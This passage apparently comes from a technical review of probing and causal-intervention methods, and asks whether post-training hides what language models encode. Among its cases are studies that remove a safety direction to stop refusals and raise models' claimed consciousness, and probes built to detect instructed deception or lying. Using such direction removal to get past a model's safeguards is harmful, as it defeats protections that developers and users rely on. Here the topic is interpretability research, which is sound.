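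Asking the question also shifted the probe score, by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the same position after an ordinary user message. A question about the length of the previous response shifted it just as much. The model's rating is therefore a poor measure of its state before the question, at least as these probes measure that state. Ratings match probe scores taken after the question more closely, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the probe is then reading the same computation that produces the rating and may partly detect the answer.

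The ratings weren't specific to the state being rated. A rating was more closely associated with its own probe than with the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the wellbeing rating had an association of 0.10 with the wellbeing probe and 0.77 with the interest probe. Larger models did no better on this measure.

Martorell and Bianchi checked the probes in two ways. First, they pushed the models along each direction, and another model could usually tell which of two responses expressed more of the state. Second, they told the models to express one pole or the other, then removed the instruction before measuring, and the probe scores moved in the right direction in all 32 combinations. These results are good evidence that the probes measure the mood a response expresses, but they do not rule out that the model has some other condition that it reports correctly and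 the probes miss. The researchers acknowledge that the probes might measure expressed emotion, and they take no position on whether models have experiences.

Pushing a model along the rated direction also changed its rating as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations. The ratings therefore depend on hidden states to some extent, even though they aren't accurate reports of one particular state. All eight models had been through post-training, so the study can't show whether that training weakened the connection.

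### Removing the safety direction raises self-attributed mind

Two studies from the same team at Google tested whether safety training affects what models claim about their own minds. Both used Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B in their instruction-tuned versions. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, computed a safety direction $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ in much the same way as Du and colleagues computed their refusal direction. They removed it from each hidden state while the model answered:

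$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top\mathbf{h}$$

This stopped refusals and also made the models rate themselves higher for consciousness, sentience, agency, personhood and having a soul. Their performance on tests of reasoning about other people's thoughts did not change significantly.

In the team's later study, *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026), these five self-ratings averaged 2.17 out of 10 before the removal and 4.77 after it. The researchers also built a "consciousness vector", the direction along which a model agrees more strongly that it is conscious. Adding this vector to the unmodified models raised the average to 7.04. The human figures come from a survey of 500 people.

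| Who or what has a mind | Original models | Safety direction removed | Consciousness vector added | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 | – |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Technology, such as robots | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Nature, such as the ocean | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| People | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 | – |

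Removing the direction raised the ratings for the ocean and for robots almost as much as it raised the self-ratings. The model's ratings of itself also didn't differ significantly from its ratings of chatbots in any condition. These results suggest that the removal broadly changed how readily the models attribute minds, or perhaps how readily they agree with unusual statements. They give little reason to think that it uncovered a belief specifically about the model.

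The result is evidence about the models' behaviour. Their low self-ratings depend partly on a direction that also controls refusal, so a denial of consciousness can't be taken as a neutral report. The higher ratings are no more trustworthy, because the researchers produced them by altering the hidden states. The consciousness vector is even less informative about whether a model is conscious, since the researchers built it from the model's agreement that it is.

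Kim and colleagues changed the models' hidden states and recorded what the models said. This is not a probe result, because they did not use hidden states to predict an independently labelled condition. They also did not give the questionnaire to the base models. A tuned model without its safety direction is only a stand-in for a model that never had safety training, so the rise from 2.17 to 4.77 doesn't measure how much training lowered the ratings. They explicitly set aside whether the models are conscious.

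In a comparison of hidden states from the base and tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, the angle between the safety direction and a direction for attributing minds widened from 100° to 110° on average across layers, while the angle between the safety direction and a direction for reasoning about other people's thoughts stayed at 86°. Post-training therefore changed how the model represents statements about minds in relation to safety. The directions come from contrasts such as attributing a mind and not attributing one, so they can show that the representation of these statements changed, but not whether any of the statements are true of the model.

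## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe's score depends only on the hidden states and the labels. If post-training changes how later layers use a hidden state but not the hidden state itself, the probe will be exactly as accurate as before, even if the information no longer affects the output. To detect such a change, researchers have to look at the output too, and usually have to alter the hidden state and check whether the output changes accordingly.

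### A two-dimensional example

Suppose that a model's hidden state for a political speech has only two components. The first, $h_1$, is +1 for speeches from party A and −1 for speeches from party B. The second, $h_2$, measures how formal the speech is. The model computes the log-odds of answering "party A" rather than "party B" as

$$s = u_1h_1 + u_2h_2$$

The base model has output weights $(u_1, u_2) = (3, 1)$. Tuning changes them to $(0, 1)$ and leaves the hidden states as they were. Take two equally formal speeches, with hidden states $(1, 0.2)$ for party A and $(-1, 0.2)$ for party B:

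$$\text{Base: } s_A = 3 + 0.2 = 3.2, \quad s_B = -3 + 0.2 = -2.8$$
$$\text{Tuned: } s_A = 0 + 0.2 = 0.2, \quad s_B = 0 + 0.2 = 0.2$$

The base model answers "party A" with a probability of 96% for the first speech and 6% for the second. The tuned model's probability is 55% for both, so its answer no longer depends on the party. A probe that checks the sign of $h_1$ classifies both speeches correctly in both models. Noise in $h_1$ would reduce the probe's accuracy equally in both models, because their hidden states are the same.

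Changing the party B speech's hidden state shows the difference that the probe misses.

| Change | New hidden state | Base model's log-odds | Tuned model's log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0.2) | −2.8 | 0.2 |
| Remove the party component | (0, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Swap in party A's component | (1, 0.2) | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Add 4 to the party component | (3, 0.2) | 9.2 | 0.2 |

The base model uses party in its decisions, but the tuned model only encodes it. Real tests are harder to interpret, mainly because researchers have to estimate which direction encodes party.

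### The gap between probe and output accuracy

The simplest test compares the probe's accuracy with the accuracy of the model's own answers to the same questions, without any intervention on the model. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) did this for nine instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used 80 yes-or-no questions about short stories whose evidence contradicts common sense, such as one set in a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. They fitted a probe to stories that agree with common sense and applied it unchanged to the 80 questions. The probe was at least 96.9% accurate in every model, while the models' answers were right 35% to 53% of the time.

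The probe was still at least 91.9% accurate at two layers fixed in advance, so choosing a favourable layer doesn't explain the gap. Ding and Zhang also passed intermediate hidden states directly through the model's output layer, a method called the logit lens. This gave a balanced accuracy of only 50% to 58%, so the output layer could not turn the information in those states into an answer.

Their random-label control is less informative than it seems. They gave each cause-and-effect pair a random label, and probes trained on these labels were 64% to 69% accurate, giving a selectivity of 0.30 to 0.36. But only 13 of the 31 pairs occurred in both the training and test sets. If the test questions were spread evenly over the pairs, perfect memorisation would have given an accuracy of about 71%, so the control probes were close to the maximum. Memorising pairs could not explain the result on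 the real labels, because each pair appears in both directions with opposite answers.

A bigger concern is that the probe may partly detect the order in which a question mentions the cause and the effect. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the probe's labels partly coincide with the format of the question. On the common-sense stories, the probe for Qwen2.5 7B was already 98.8% accurate by layer 4, which seems early for a conclusion drawn from the story's evidence. Across five wordings of the questions, a probe trained on one wording averaged only 67% accuracy on the others.

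The accuracy of the model's answers can also mislead. Two of the models answered "Yes" to every question, which gives an accuracy of 47.5%. Such a model may still assign "Yes" a higher probability when that answer is correct, which accuracy would not show. Comparing the probe's AUC with the AUC of the model's Yes/No score would be fairer. The question format also matters. Qwen2.5 7B succeeded on 26% of plain questions about the cause, but on 99% when it could choose between two labelled arrows.

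The base model is the most important control when testing whether post-training suppressed anything. In the base versions of Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, the probes were at least 99.4% accurate, while the Yes/No answers were about 51% accurate. Since this gap existed before post-training, it is not evidence of suppression.

### Removing a direction

If a model uses a direction, removing it should change the output. To test this, researchers subtract each hidden state's component along that direction and measure how much worse the model does at its usual task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues developed this test in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) using BERT, an older language model that predicts a word from the words on both sides of it.

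Removing one probe's direction is often not enough, because a new probe may find the same property along another direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeatedly fits a probe and removes its directions until no probe does better than the majority class. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. They removed directions from the last layer's hidden states. Before any removal, BERT predicted the word from these states with about 94% accuracy.

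| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

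The probes could detect where phrases start and end, but removing this information did not make BERT worse at predicting words. Removing the broad part of speech lowered its word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by about 4. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much word-prediction accuracy fell after removal, although six properties are too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship.

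The result for grammatical relations is much less clear. INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's hidden states, and removing 738 random directions was nearly as harmful. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated part of the experiment and found that random removal did more damage than INLP for two of the three properties tested. Without the random control, general damage to the model would have looked like evidence that BERT used those properties.

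More precise removal methods gave clearer results. Mean projection removes one direction per class, from the average hidden state of the other classes to the average of that class. For a yes-or-no attribute, it removes just one direction in total. Removing the 45 directions for detailed parts of speech lowered BERT's word accuracy from 94.1% to 65.4%, while removing 45 random directions lowered it only to 93.9%. LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a label, lowered accuracy to 71.0%. BERT therefore uses parts of speech, but much less than INLP had suggested.

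Even one direction can cause problems if the estimate is slightly wrong. In the two-dimensional example, suppose party A's training speeches were more formal, so the fitted probe has weights $(0.8, 0.6)$ instead of $(1, 0)$. Removing this direction changes the two hidden states as follows:

$$(1,\ 0.2) \to (0.26,\ -0.35), \qquad (-1,\ 0.2) \to (-0.46,\ 0.61)$$

The first component still differs between the parties, so a new probe could separate them. The tuned model does not use the party, but its log-odds also change, from 0.2 to −0.35 and 0.61, because the removal changed formality, which the model uses.

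*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes using validation probes to measure both kinds of error. An intervention is complete if it fully changes the target property and selective if it leaves other properties alone. Elazar and colleagues checked selectivity by giving BERT the removed labels back and retraining its output layer. This restored most of the lost accuracy for every property except grammatical relations, which suggests that INLP had removed other information along with the grammatical relations.

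A model may use information even if removing it has no effect. It may have another copy, or attention may bring the information back from an earlier token. The model may also have used the information before the layer where the researcher removed it, as Elazar and colleagues suggest for phrase boundaries.

The choice of direction can also make a large effect almost inevitable. Ding and Zhang paired each question with one that reversed the cause and effect, and found the direction along which the paired hidden states differed most. Removing it near the end of Qwen2.5 7B made the output probabilities for the two questions 96% more alike, while removing a random direction made them no more alike. But removing the largest difference between two hidden states just before the output should make the outputs more alike, whatever that difference represents. Using LEACE to remove the label made the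 outputs only 22% more alike, so much of the effect probably came from something other than the label.

### Which parts of the probe's direction affect the output

A probe's direction can combine parts that affect the output with parts that don't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tried to separate the two kinds in the tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. They instructed the model to answer deceptively when labeling factual statements as true or false. At layer 20, a probe separated the true statements from the false ones with an AUC of 0.98.

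Tiwari and colleagues broke down each hidden state with a sparse autoencoder that had 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's, and separately by how sensitive the output was to each one, which they estimated from the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. This is about 20 times the number expected by chance, but most of the features closest to the probe's direction were not among those the output was most sensitive to.

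They then subtracted groups of features from the hidden states. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time.

The 27% figure is at the high end of the results. Across five repeated samples, shared features changed an average of 10.5% of answers, and probe-only features changed 5.9%. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the figures were 12.2% and 8.5%, a smaller gap. The researchers chose shared features partly for their estimated effect on the output, which gave them an advantage. That can't fully explain the gap, since features chosen for estimated effect alone changed only 5.4% of answers.

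The paper's title overstates its results. Removing the probe's entire direction changed 18.1% of answers, so this probe reads information that affects the output. The results better support the conclusion that researchers can't identify the influential features from the probe's weights alone.

Coherence checks are meant to ensure that an intervention hasn't broken the model, but the experiment also shows that they can be too easy to pass. Tiwari and colleagues counted any answer of "True" or "False" as coherent, so a model that always answered "False" would have passed. In one test, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The intervention may therefore have made the model less likely to answer "True" without affecting how it evaluates individual statements. A stricter check would include unrelated questions with known answers.

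### Swapping hidden states between prompts

A swap replaces the information with a value the model computed for another prompt, so it is less likely than removal to create an unusual hidden state. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes this kind of swap, called activation patching, as a test of whether information is sufficient to produce a behaviour, whereas removal tests how the model behaves without it.

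Copying a whole hidden state is the least specific kind of swap, because it transfers everything else in the state along with what the probe reads. Ding and Zhang took 42 questions that Qwen2.5 7B had answered wrongly and replaced the last token's hidden state, near the end of the network, with one from a matched common-sense question (the donor). The model then answered 57% of them correctly, well above the result with random donors. That late in the network, the hidden state may already contain the answer to the donor question. And because all 42 answers were originally wrong, any switch between "Yes" and "No" counted as an improvement.

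A more specific method swaps only the component along one direction. For a direction $\mathbf{v}$ of length 1 and prompts $A$ and $B$, the new hidden state for $B$ is

$$\mathbf{h}_B' = \mathbf{h}_B + (\mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{h}_A - \mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{h}_B)\,\mathbf{v}$$

When Ding and Zhang changed only the component along their direction, accuracy rose by at most 2.5 points. With 80 questions, they could not reliably detect changes smaller than about ten points, so they don't treat this as proof that the direction has no effect.

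A successful swap along one direction can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a small network whose output equals its input. For an input $x$, the hidden state is $(x, 0, x)$ and the output is

$$y = 0\times h_1 + 2\times h_2 + 1\times h_3$$

Only the third component normally carries the input to the output. Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden state is $(1, 0, 1)$, and a researcher swaps in the component along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from a run with input 5. The hidden state becomes $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output becomes $2\times2 + 1 = 5$, as if the network had received 5, even though this direction doesn't include the third component. The first component differs between the two inputs but can't affect the output, and the second can affect it but is zero in every normal run. Swapping along a direction that combines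 them lets the difference in the first component change the second, and therefore the output, which never happens when the network runs by itself.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete a sentence about Mary and John in which John gives a bottle of milk to someone. Swapping one direction inside an MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47%, even though swapping the layer's entire activation did not reduce it at all. With the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero removed, the reduction was only 13.5%. Swapping a direction in the full hidden state reduced the preference by 141%, so the model tended to prefer the wrong name, and the reduction was still 127% after the same correction.

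Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this check can reject a pathway the model really uses. In the small network, it removes 80% of the effect of swapping the third component, which the network does use. They also point out that swapping the MLP direction changed GPT-2's choice of name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they would count as a failure to find anything. Both objections are reasonable. Makelov and colleagues argue that directions in full hidden states are less prone to the problem, so it is a smaller risk for most of the probes used to study post-training. A large effect from swapping one direction is still suspicious if swapping the whole activation at the same place has no effect.

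### Adding a direction

Steering a model by adding a direction is easy but gives weaker evidence that the model normally uses that direction, partly because the estimated direction may include other properties. In the two-dimensional example, adding five times the imperfect probe direction $(0.8, 0.6)$ changes the party B speech's hidden state to $(3, 3.2)$. The tuned model's log-odds rise from 0.2 to 3.2, so the probability of "party A" goes from 55% to 96%. The whole increase comes from formality, because the tuned model still ignores $h_1$.

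Adding the correct direction can also produce a misleading result if it pushes the hidden state outside its normal range. Suppose that the tuned model also has a neuron that adds $2\max(0,\ h_1 - 3)$ to the log-odds. For real speeches, $h_1$ is always +1 or −1, so the neuron is inactive, and removing or swapping the party component would have no effect. If a researcher adds 5 to the party B speech's first component, however, $h_1$ becomes 4, the neuron adds 2, and the probability of "party A" rises to 90%. The experiment shows how the model responds to an extreme value that does not occur in normal use.

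When researchers add a vector to a model's hidden states, they should compare its length with the normal length of those states. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, reports the length of each added vector as a fraction of the average hidden state's length at that layer. This makes results more comparable between models. It is useful for comparing a base model with its tuned version because post-training can change the scale of the hidden states.

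The usual control is to add random vectors of the same length. This shows that not just any disturbance would produce the effect, but it's a fairly easy test to pass because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction that matters. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared three kinds of random control for a direction meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. They also scaled each vector so that all of them changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount.

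The real direction, an average of differences between paired examples, moved the model's score for the less sycophantic answer by 4.23. The 95th percentile of this effect was 2.35 among 320 fully random directions and 3.84 among directions drawn from the eight dimensions in which hidden states vary most. For a third control, Luo and colleagues flipped the sign of each difference at random before averaging. The 95th percentile was then 4.12, and 4 of the 320 vectors had a larger effect than the real direction.

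This control is too strict in one respect. Many of the paired differences lie close to a single line, so their average tends to stay near that line even after random sign flips. A quarter of the control vectors had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the real direction, and the four with the largest effects had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93, so they were partial copies of it. Collecting more pairs wouldn't necessarily help, because the control vector and its component along the real direction shrink at about the same rate as pairs are added. Reporting the cosines shows which controls really differed from the real direction.

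Steering can damage a model even when its answers still look normal. Raj steered four tuned models towards or away from seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, and limited how much accuracy each could lose on three general benchmarks. With a limit of one percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings both changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on new data, compared with 72.7% with a limit of three points. Some settings that passed still harmed abilities the benchmarks did not cover.

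An intervention that fails to change the output is also weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works less well when the differences between paired examples point in inconsistent directions. Their average is then a poor summary of how the model represents the behaviour, so steering can fail even if the model uses the information. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a probe detected false premises in Minerva-7B with 77% accuracy, but intervening on its direction did not control the model's false answers. The paper concludes that the probe found a real representation that the model does not use to produce those answers, but a direction that poorly summarises the representation could also explain the result.

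Results can also differ between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether four models represent category relations, such as which larger group something belongs to. Linear maps recovered these relations in all four. Changing the hidden states along the corresponding directions affected word predictions fairly strongly in two Llama models, but often only weakly in Qwen3 14B.

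### A case where tuning connected information to the output

The clearest comparison of a base model with its tuned version found the reverse of suppression. In *Decoded but Unused* (2026), Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz tested whether Gemma 3 4B's moral judgements depend on how a story is told. They wrote a sympathetic and a condemning version of each of 100 moral dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*. They measured the model's judgement as the difference between its logits, or raw output scores, for "Yes" and "No". The shift is this difference for the sympathetic version minus that for the condemning one.

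| Measure | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy for the framing, best layer | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Average shift in judgement (logits) | +0.04 | +12.18 |
| Dilemmas with a positive shift | 51% | 83% |
| Alignment with the judgement direction, layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

The probe distinguished the two framings almost equally well in both models. This isn't surprising, because the prompt's wording reveals the framing. In one dilemma, the person responsible narrates the sympathetic version and a victim narrates the condemning one. A classifier given only the prompt text might do just as well.

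The base model's average shift between condemning and sympathetic versions was indistinguishable from zero, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.16. The tuned model's average shift was 12.18 logits, which multiplies the odds of "Yes" over "No" by nearly 200,000. Its average score was close to zero for sympathetic versions and about −12 for condemning ones, a near-certain "No". The shift was similar, at 10.78, on a smaller set of ten dilemmas with matched style and length.

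Konrad and colleagues then examined how the framing could reach the output. At each layer, they took the mean difference between sympathetic and condemning versions as the framing direction and compared it with the judgement direction, which is the difference between the output weights for "Yes" and "No". At layer 25, the cosine between the two directions was 8.4 times larger in the tuned model than in the base model. This ratio overstates the change, because the base model's cosine was close to what two random directions would give. The angle between the directions fell from about 87° to about 72°. The cosine also doesn't predict the size of the effect. The tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B had a peak cosine of 0.25, but its judgements shifted by only 3.60 logits.

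The interventions on the tuned model provide the causal evidence. Konrad and colleagues swapped the last token's hidden state at layer 20 between the two versions of a dilemma and calculated how much of the original difference in judgement this reproduced:

$$R = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{original}}{\text{donor} - \text{original}}$$

Each term is the model's Yes-minus-No score, so $R = 1$ means the swap fully reproduced the donor's judgement. In the 83 dilemmas where the two judgements differed by at least two logits, moving the condemning state into the sympathetic version gave $R = 0.89$, and the opposite swap gave $R = 0.52$. The researchers suggest that the first swap was more effective because the model tends to condemn by default.

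Swapping a whole hidden state also transfers other information, so they then removed only the four directions that captured most of the difference between the framings. They first made these directions perpendicular to the judgement direction, so that removing them would not directly erase the answer. The removal reduced the shift by 82% at layer 20, compared with at most 23% for any of 20 sets of four random directions. The model therefore uses something in these directions to reach its judgement, although they may include the tone or the narrator's point of view as well as moral framing.

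They also tested individual attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer. They selected the ten heads whose outputs contributed most to the shift and replaced each head's output with its average across prompts, which keeps the hidden state within a more normal range than setting the output to zero. The shift fell 59%, from 12.18 to 5.04. Doing the same to random sets of ten heads changed the shift by only +0.23 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.95. The selected heads clearly matter, but the remaining 41% of the shift must come from elsewhere.

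The alignment seems fairly specific to moral content. When Konrad and colleagues used positive and negative descriptions of things like food and music, the alignment at layer 25 was only 0.02. It stayed near zero when they added the moral question to them. All ten tuned models they tested, from three model families, gave more favourable judgements of the sympathetic versions, but only Gemma 3 4B had a base model for comparison.

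Another possible explanation for the base model's result is that it does not treat the prompt as a question to answer with "Yes" or "No". The framing could still influence how it continues the story, which this measure would miss. "Unused" therefore means that the framing did not affect this particular judgement. The two models may differ partly because the tuned model has learned to answer questions.

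Even so, the comparison shows why finding information in a base model's hidden states doesn't establish that the base model used it. A claim that post-training disconnected information from the output needs evidence of use before tuning as well as reduced use afterwards. Agreement between probe predictions and pairwise rankings can't provide this, and Tam's partisan direction came from the tuned model alone. A researcher should run the same intervention on both models, with comparable strength, and subtract the effect of random directions from each:

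$$\text{loss of use} = (E_{\text{base}} - R_{\text{base}}) - (E_{\text{tuned}} - R_{\text{tuned}})$$

Here $E$ is the average change in output from the real intervention and $R$ is the average change from the random ones. In the two-dimensional example, swapping in the other party's component changes the base model's log-odds by 6 and the tuned model's by 0. If a random direction has no effect, the loss of use is 6. For moral framing in Gemma 3 4B, the loss of use would almost certainly be negative.

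## What high and low probe scores establish

Researchers often cite a good probe score as evidence that a model "still knows" something after RLHF. That phrase can mean several things, and a probe score alone supports only the weakest. The table orders the claims from weakest to strongest, using the party behind a political speech as the example.

| Claim | Evidence required | Commonest false step to the next claim |
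|---|---|---|
| Party is linearly decodable | Held-out score above the majority class and shuffled labels | Assuming that the model worked out the party, when the wording gives it away |
| The model computed party beyond what the text gives away | Clear margin over text-only classifiers and an untrained copy | Assuming that the information dates from pre-training |
| The information survived post-training | Refitted and transferred probes on the base and tuned models | Assuming that the tuned model still uses it |
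| The output depends on it | Interventions with larger effects than random directions | Treating anything that affects the output as a belief |
| The model believes it, or is in that state | Consistent use across topics, wordings and roles, though no test is generally accepted | – |

The order isn't strict, since a tuned model can also use information its base model lacked. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes between information that can be decoded from a model and information the model uses.

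Even with good baselines, the probe may track a property that merely correlates with the intended one, or the model may represent a claim as something people say without representing it as true.

### Properties that accompany the label

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested a type of probe meant to detect whether a model believes a statement. The probes were small neural networks trained on LLaMA 30B's hidden states for true and false statements about topics such as animals and cities. They were 81–83% accurate on scientific facts, a topic left out of training. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, below chance. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to 53–60%.

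The probes may have detected how strongly the model associates the earth, the sun and orbiting, and ignored the "not". A text-only classifier might not expose this, because the association comes from what the model has learned rather than from the wording of the prompt.

Bürger and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2024, which *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) summarises. They found that truth occupies two dimensions, not one. In simplified form, let $\tau$ be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let $\pi$ be +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The relevant part of the hidden state is then

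$$\mathbf{h} = \tau(\mathbf{g} + \pi\mathbf{q})$$

where $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{q}$ are perpendicular. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction $\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{q}$. It gives a true negated statement the score

$$(\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{q})^\top(\mathbf{g}-\mathbf{q}) = \|\mathbf{g}\|^2 - \|\mathbf{q}\|^2$$

If $\mathbf{q}$ is longer than $\mathbf{g}$, the probe gets every negated statement wrong, even though $\mathbf{g}$ alone would classify both negated and unnegated statements correctly. The failure would come from the training data, not from a lack of information about truth.

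The failure also depends partly on the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B but succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues counted any AUC above 0.5 as success, a lenient threshold, but their results are still good evidence against the claim that such probes can't generalise to negation.

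It doesn't answer Levinstein and Herrmann's more general objection. Researchers can label only statements whose truth they are sure of, and most such statements are also widely believed, easy to verify and acceptable to say. A probe that detects "true and commonly believed" would score as well on these statements as one that detects truth.

Logical consistency doesn't remove the ambiguity either. One unsupervised method, contrast-consistent search, requires a probe's scores for a statement and its negation to add up to 1. But for any statement $x$ and any property $P$,

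$$\Pr(x \land P(x)) + \Pr(\lnot x \lor \lnot P(x)) = 1$$

so "true and commonly believed" can meet the requirement too. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method, its accuracy was only 50–57%, and the probes had usually learned to detect negation.

A more direct test separates truth from the properties that usually accompany it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) does this with three datasets. In one, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets and the possible answers are "(13)" and "[11]", so only the false answer follows the instruction. Another uses earlier examples to make false answers more likely than true ones. In the third, the model plays a character who privately holds a false belief.

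Eight published probes for truth, deception or lying each failed at least one of these tests. A new linear probe passed all three. However, von Klinski and colleagues designed it in response to these failures and trained it partly on answers that conflict with instructions, so it still needs testing on properties they did not anticipate.

### Predicting the hidden state from properties

Another way to handle correlated properties is to include them all in one analysis. In *Conditional probing* (2021), Hewitt and colleagues measured how much a representation helps predict a label beyond what a chosen baseline, such as word identity, provides.

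In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual direction of prediction with an encoding probe, a ridge regression that predicts the hidden state from a list of properties. To test a property, they remove it, refit the regression and calculate how much the unexplained share of variance, $U = 1 - R^2$, rises. If grammatical category explains no variance beyond what word identity already explains, removing it won't raise $U$, even if an ordinary probe can predict the category accurately from the hidden state.

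Ordinary probes and encoding probes gave different results for wav2vec2, a speech model. Ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. But in the encoding probe, which predicts hidden states from features like these, removing the speech-sound features raised unexplained variance more than removing speaker identity did. After fine-tuning for speech recognition, ordinary probes could still identify speakers from the top layers, but speaker identity explained very little of the variance in the hidden states there. An encoding probe could show the same kind of change in a language model after RLHF, where a property might remain decodable while explaining less of the variance.

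Shen and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes syntax as well as words, because grammatical features explained variance that word vectors did not. However, their grammatical features included word position and sentence length, so part of the variance these features explained may not be grammatical.

The encoding probe could also test whether Shrivastava and Holtzman's probe detects general development instead of IQ estimates. A researcher could predict the hidden state for each country from its region, wealth, life expectancy and elicited IQ figure, then check whether removing the IQ figures changes the accuracy of predictions on held-out countries. With only 222 countries, this test could miss a small contribution from the IQ figures.

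The method can separate only the properties that researchers include, and a property described by many numbers has an advantage over one described by few. It also doesn't measure whether the model uses a property. A property that explains a tiny share of the variance could still determine the model's answer, for example when two hidden states differ only slightly but lie on opposite sides of a decision boundary.

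### Encoding a claim without endorsing it

Pre-training text includes reports of people's beliefs, including ones the writer rejects. To predict an astrologer's next sentence, a model needs information about astrology, whether or not it would present astrology as true in other contexts. Similarly, the model's hidden state for a country could encode the IQ figure that some websites give for it. A probe would predict that figure equally well whether the model treats it as a fact or as something people say. A jailbreak that asks for a number could also elicit the figure in either case.

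von Klinski and colleagues tested a related ambiguity with 15 characters, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They collected 8,916 true and false answers from three models, then placed both kinds of answer under the character's prompt so that the prompt could not reveal the label. Many existing probes failed to separate the answers.

They defined a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's default belief, meaning the answer it gave consistently in five samples as an ordinary helpful assistant. This definition is practical for a tuned model but less useful for deciding what survived RLHF, because post-training shapes the assistant's default answers. A base model may have no comparable default, since it continues text by many kinds of writers.

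Researchers can look for signs that a model endorses a claim by giving it a decision that depends on the claim but doesn't mention it. For example, they could ask the model to divide a tutoring budget between several countries' schools, then intervene on the IQ direction. A change in how the model divides the budget would be better evidence that it relies on the IQ figures than a number obtained with a jailbreak, though a correlated property such as wealth could still explain the change.

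### From representation to belief

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property: the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. If a probe succeeds, the pattern meets the first criterion. To test whether the system uses the information, Harding applies an intervention that makes probes less certain about the property but barely changes their predictions of other properties.

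The output also has to get worse in the expected way. If a model gives "is" a probability of 99% after "the man with the children", removing information about singular and plural should move the probabilities towards an even split between "is" and "are". A switch to "was" would show that the intervention had disturbed something else.

Probing studies test the misrepresentation criterion least often. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical because its hidden state marks "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the hidden state to mark the word as a noun should correct the answer. The equivalent test for political speeches would use speeches that a model assigns to the wrong party. Correcting only the party component of the hidden state should then correct the model's answer.

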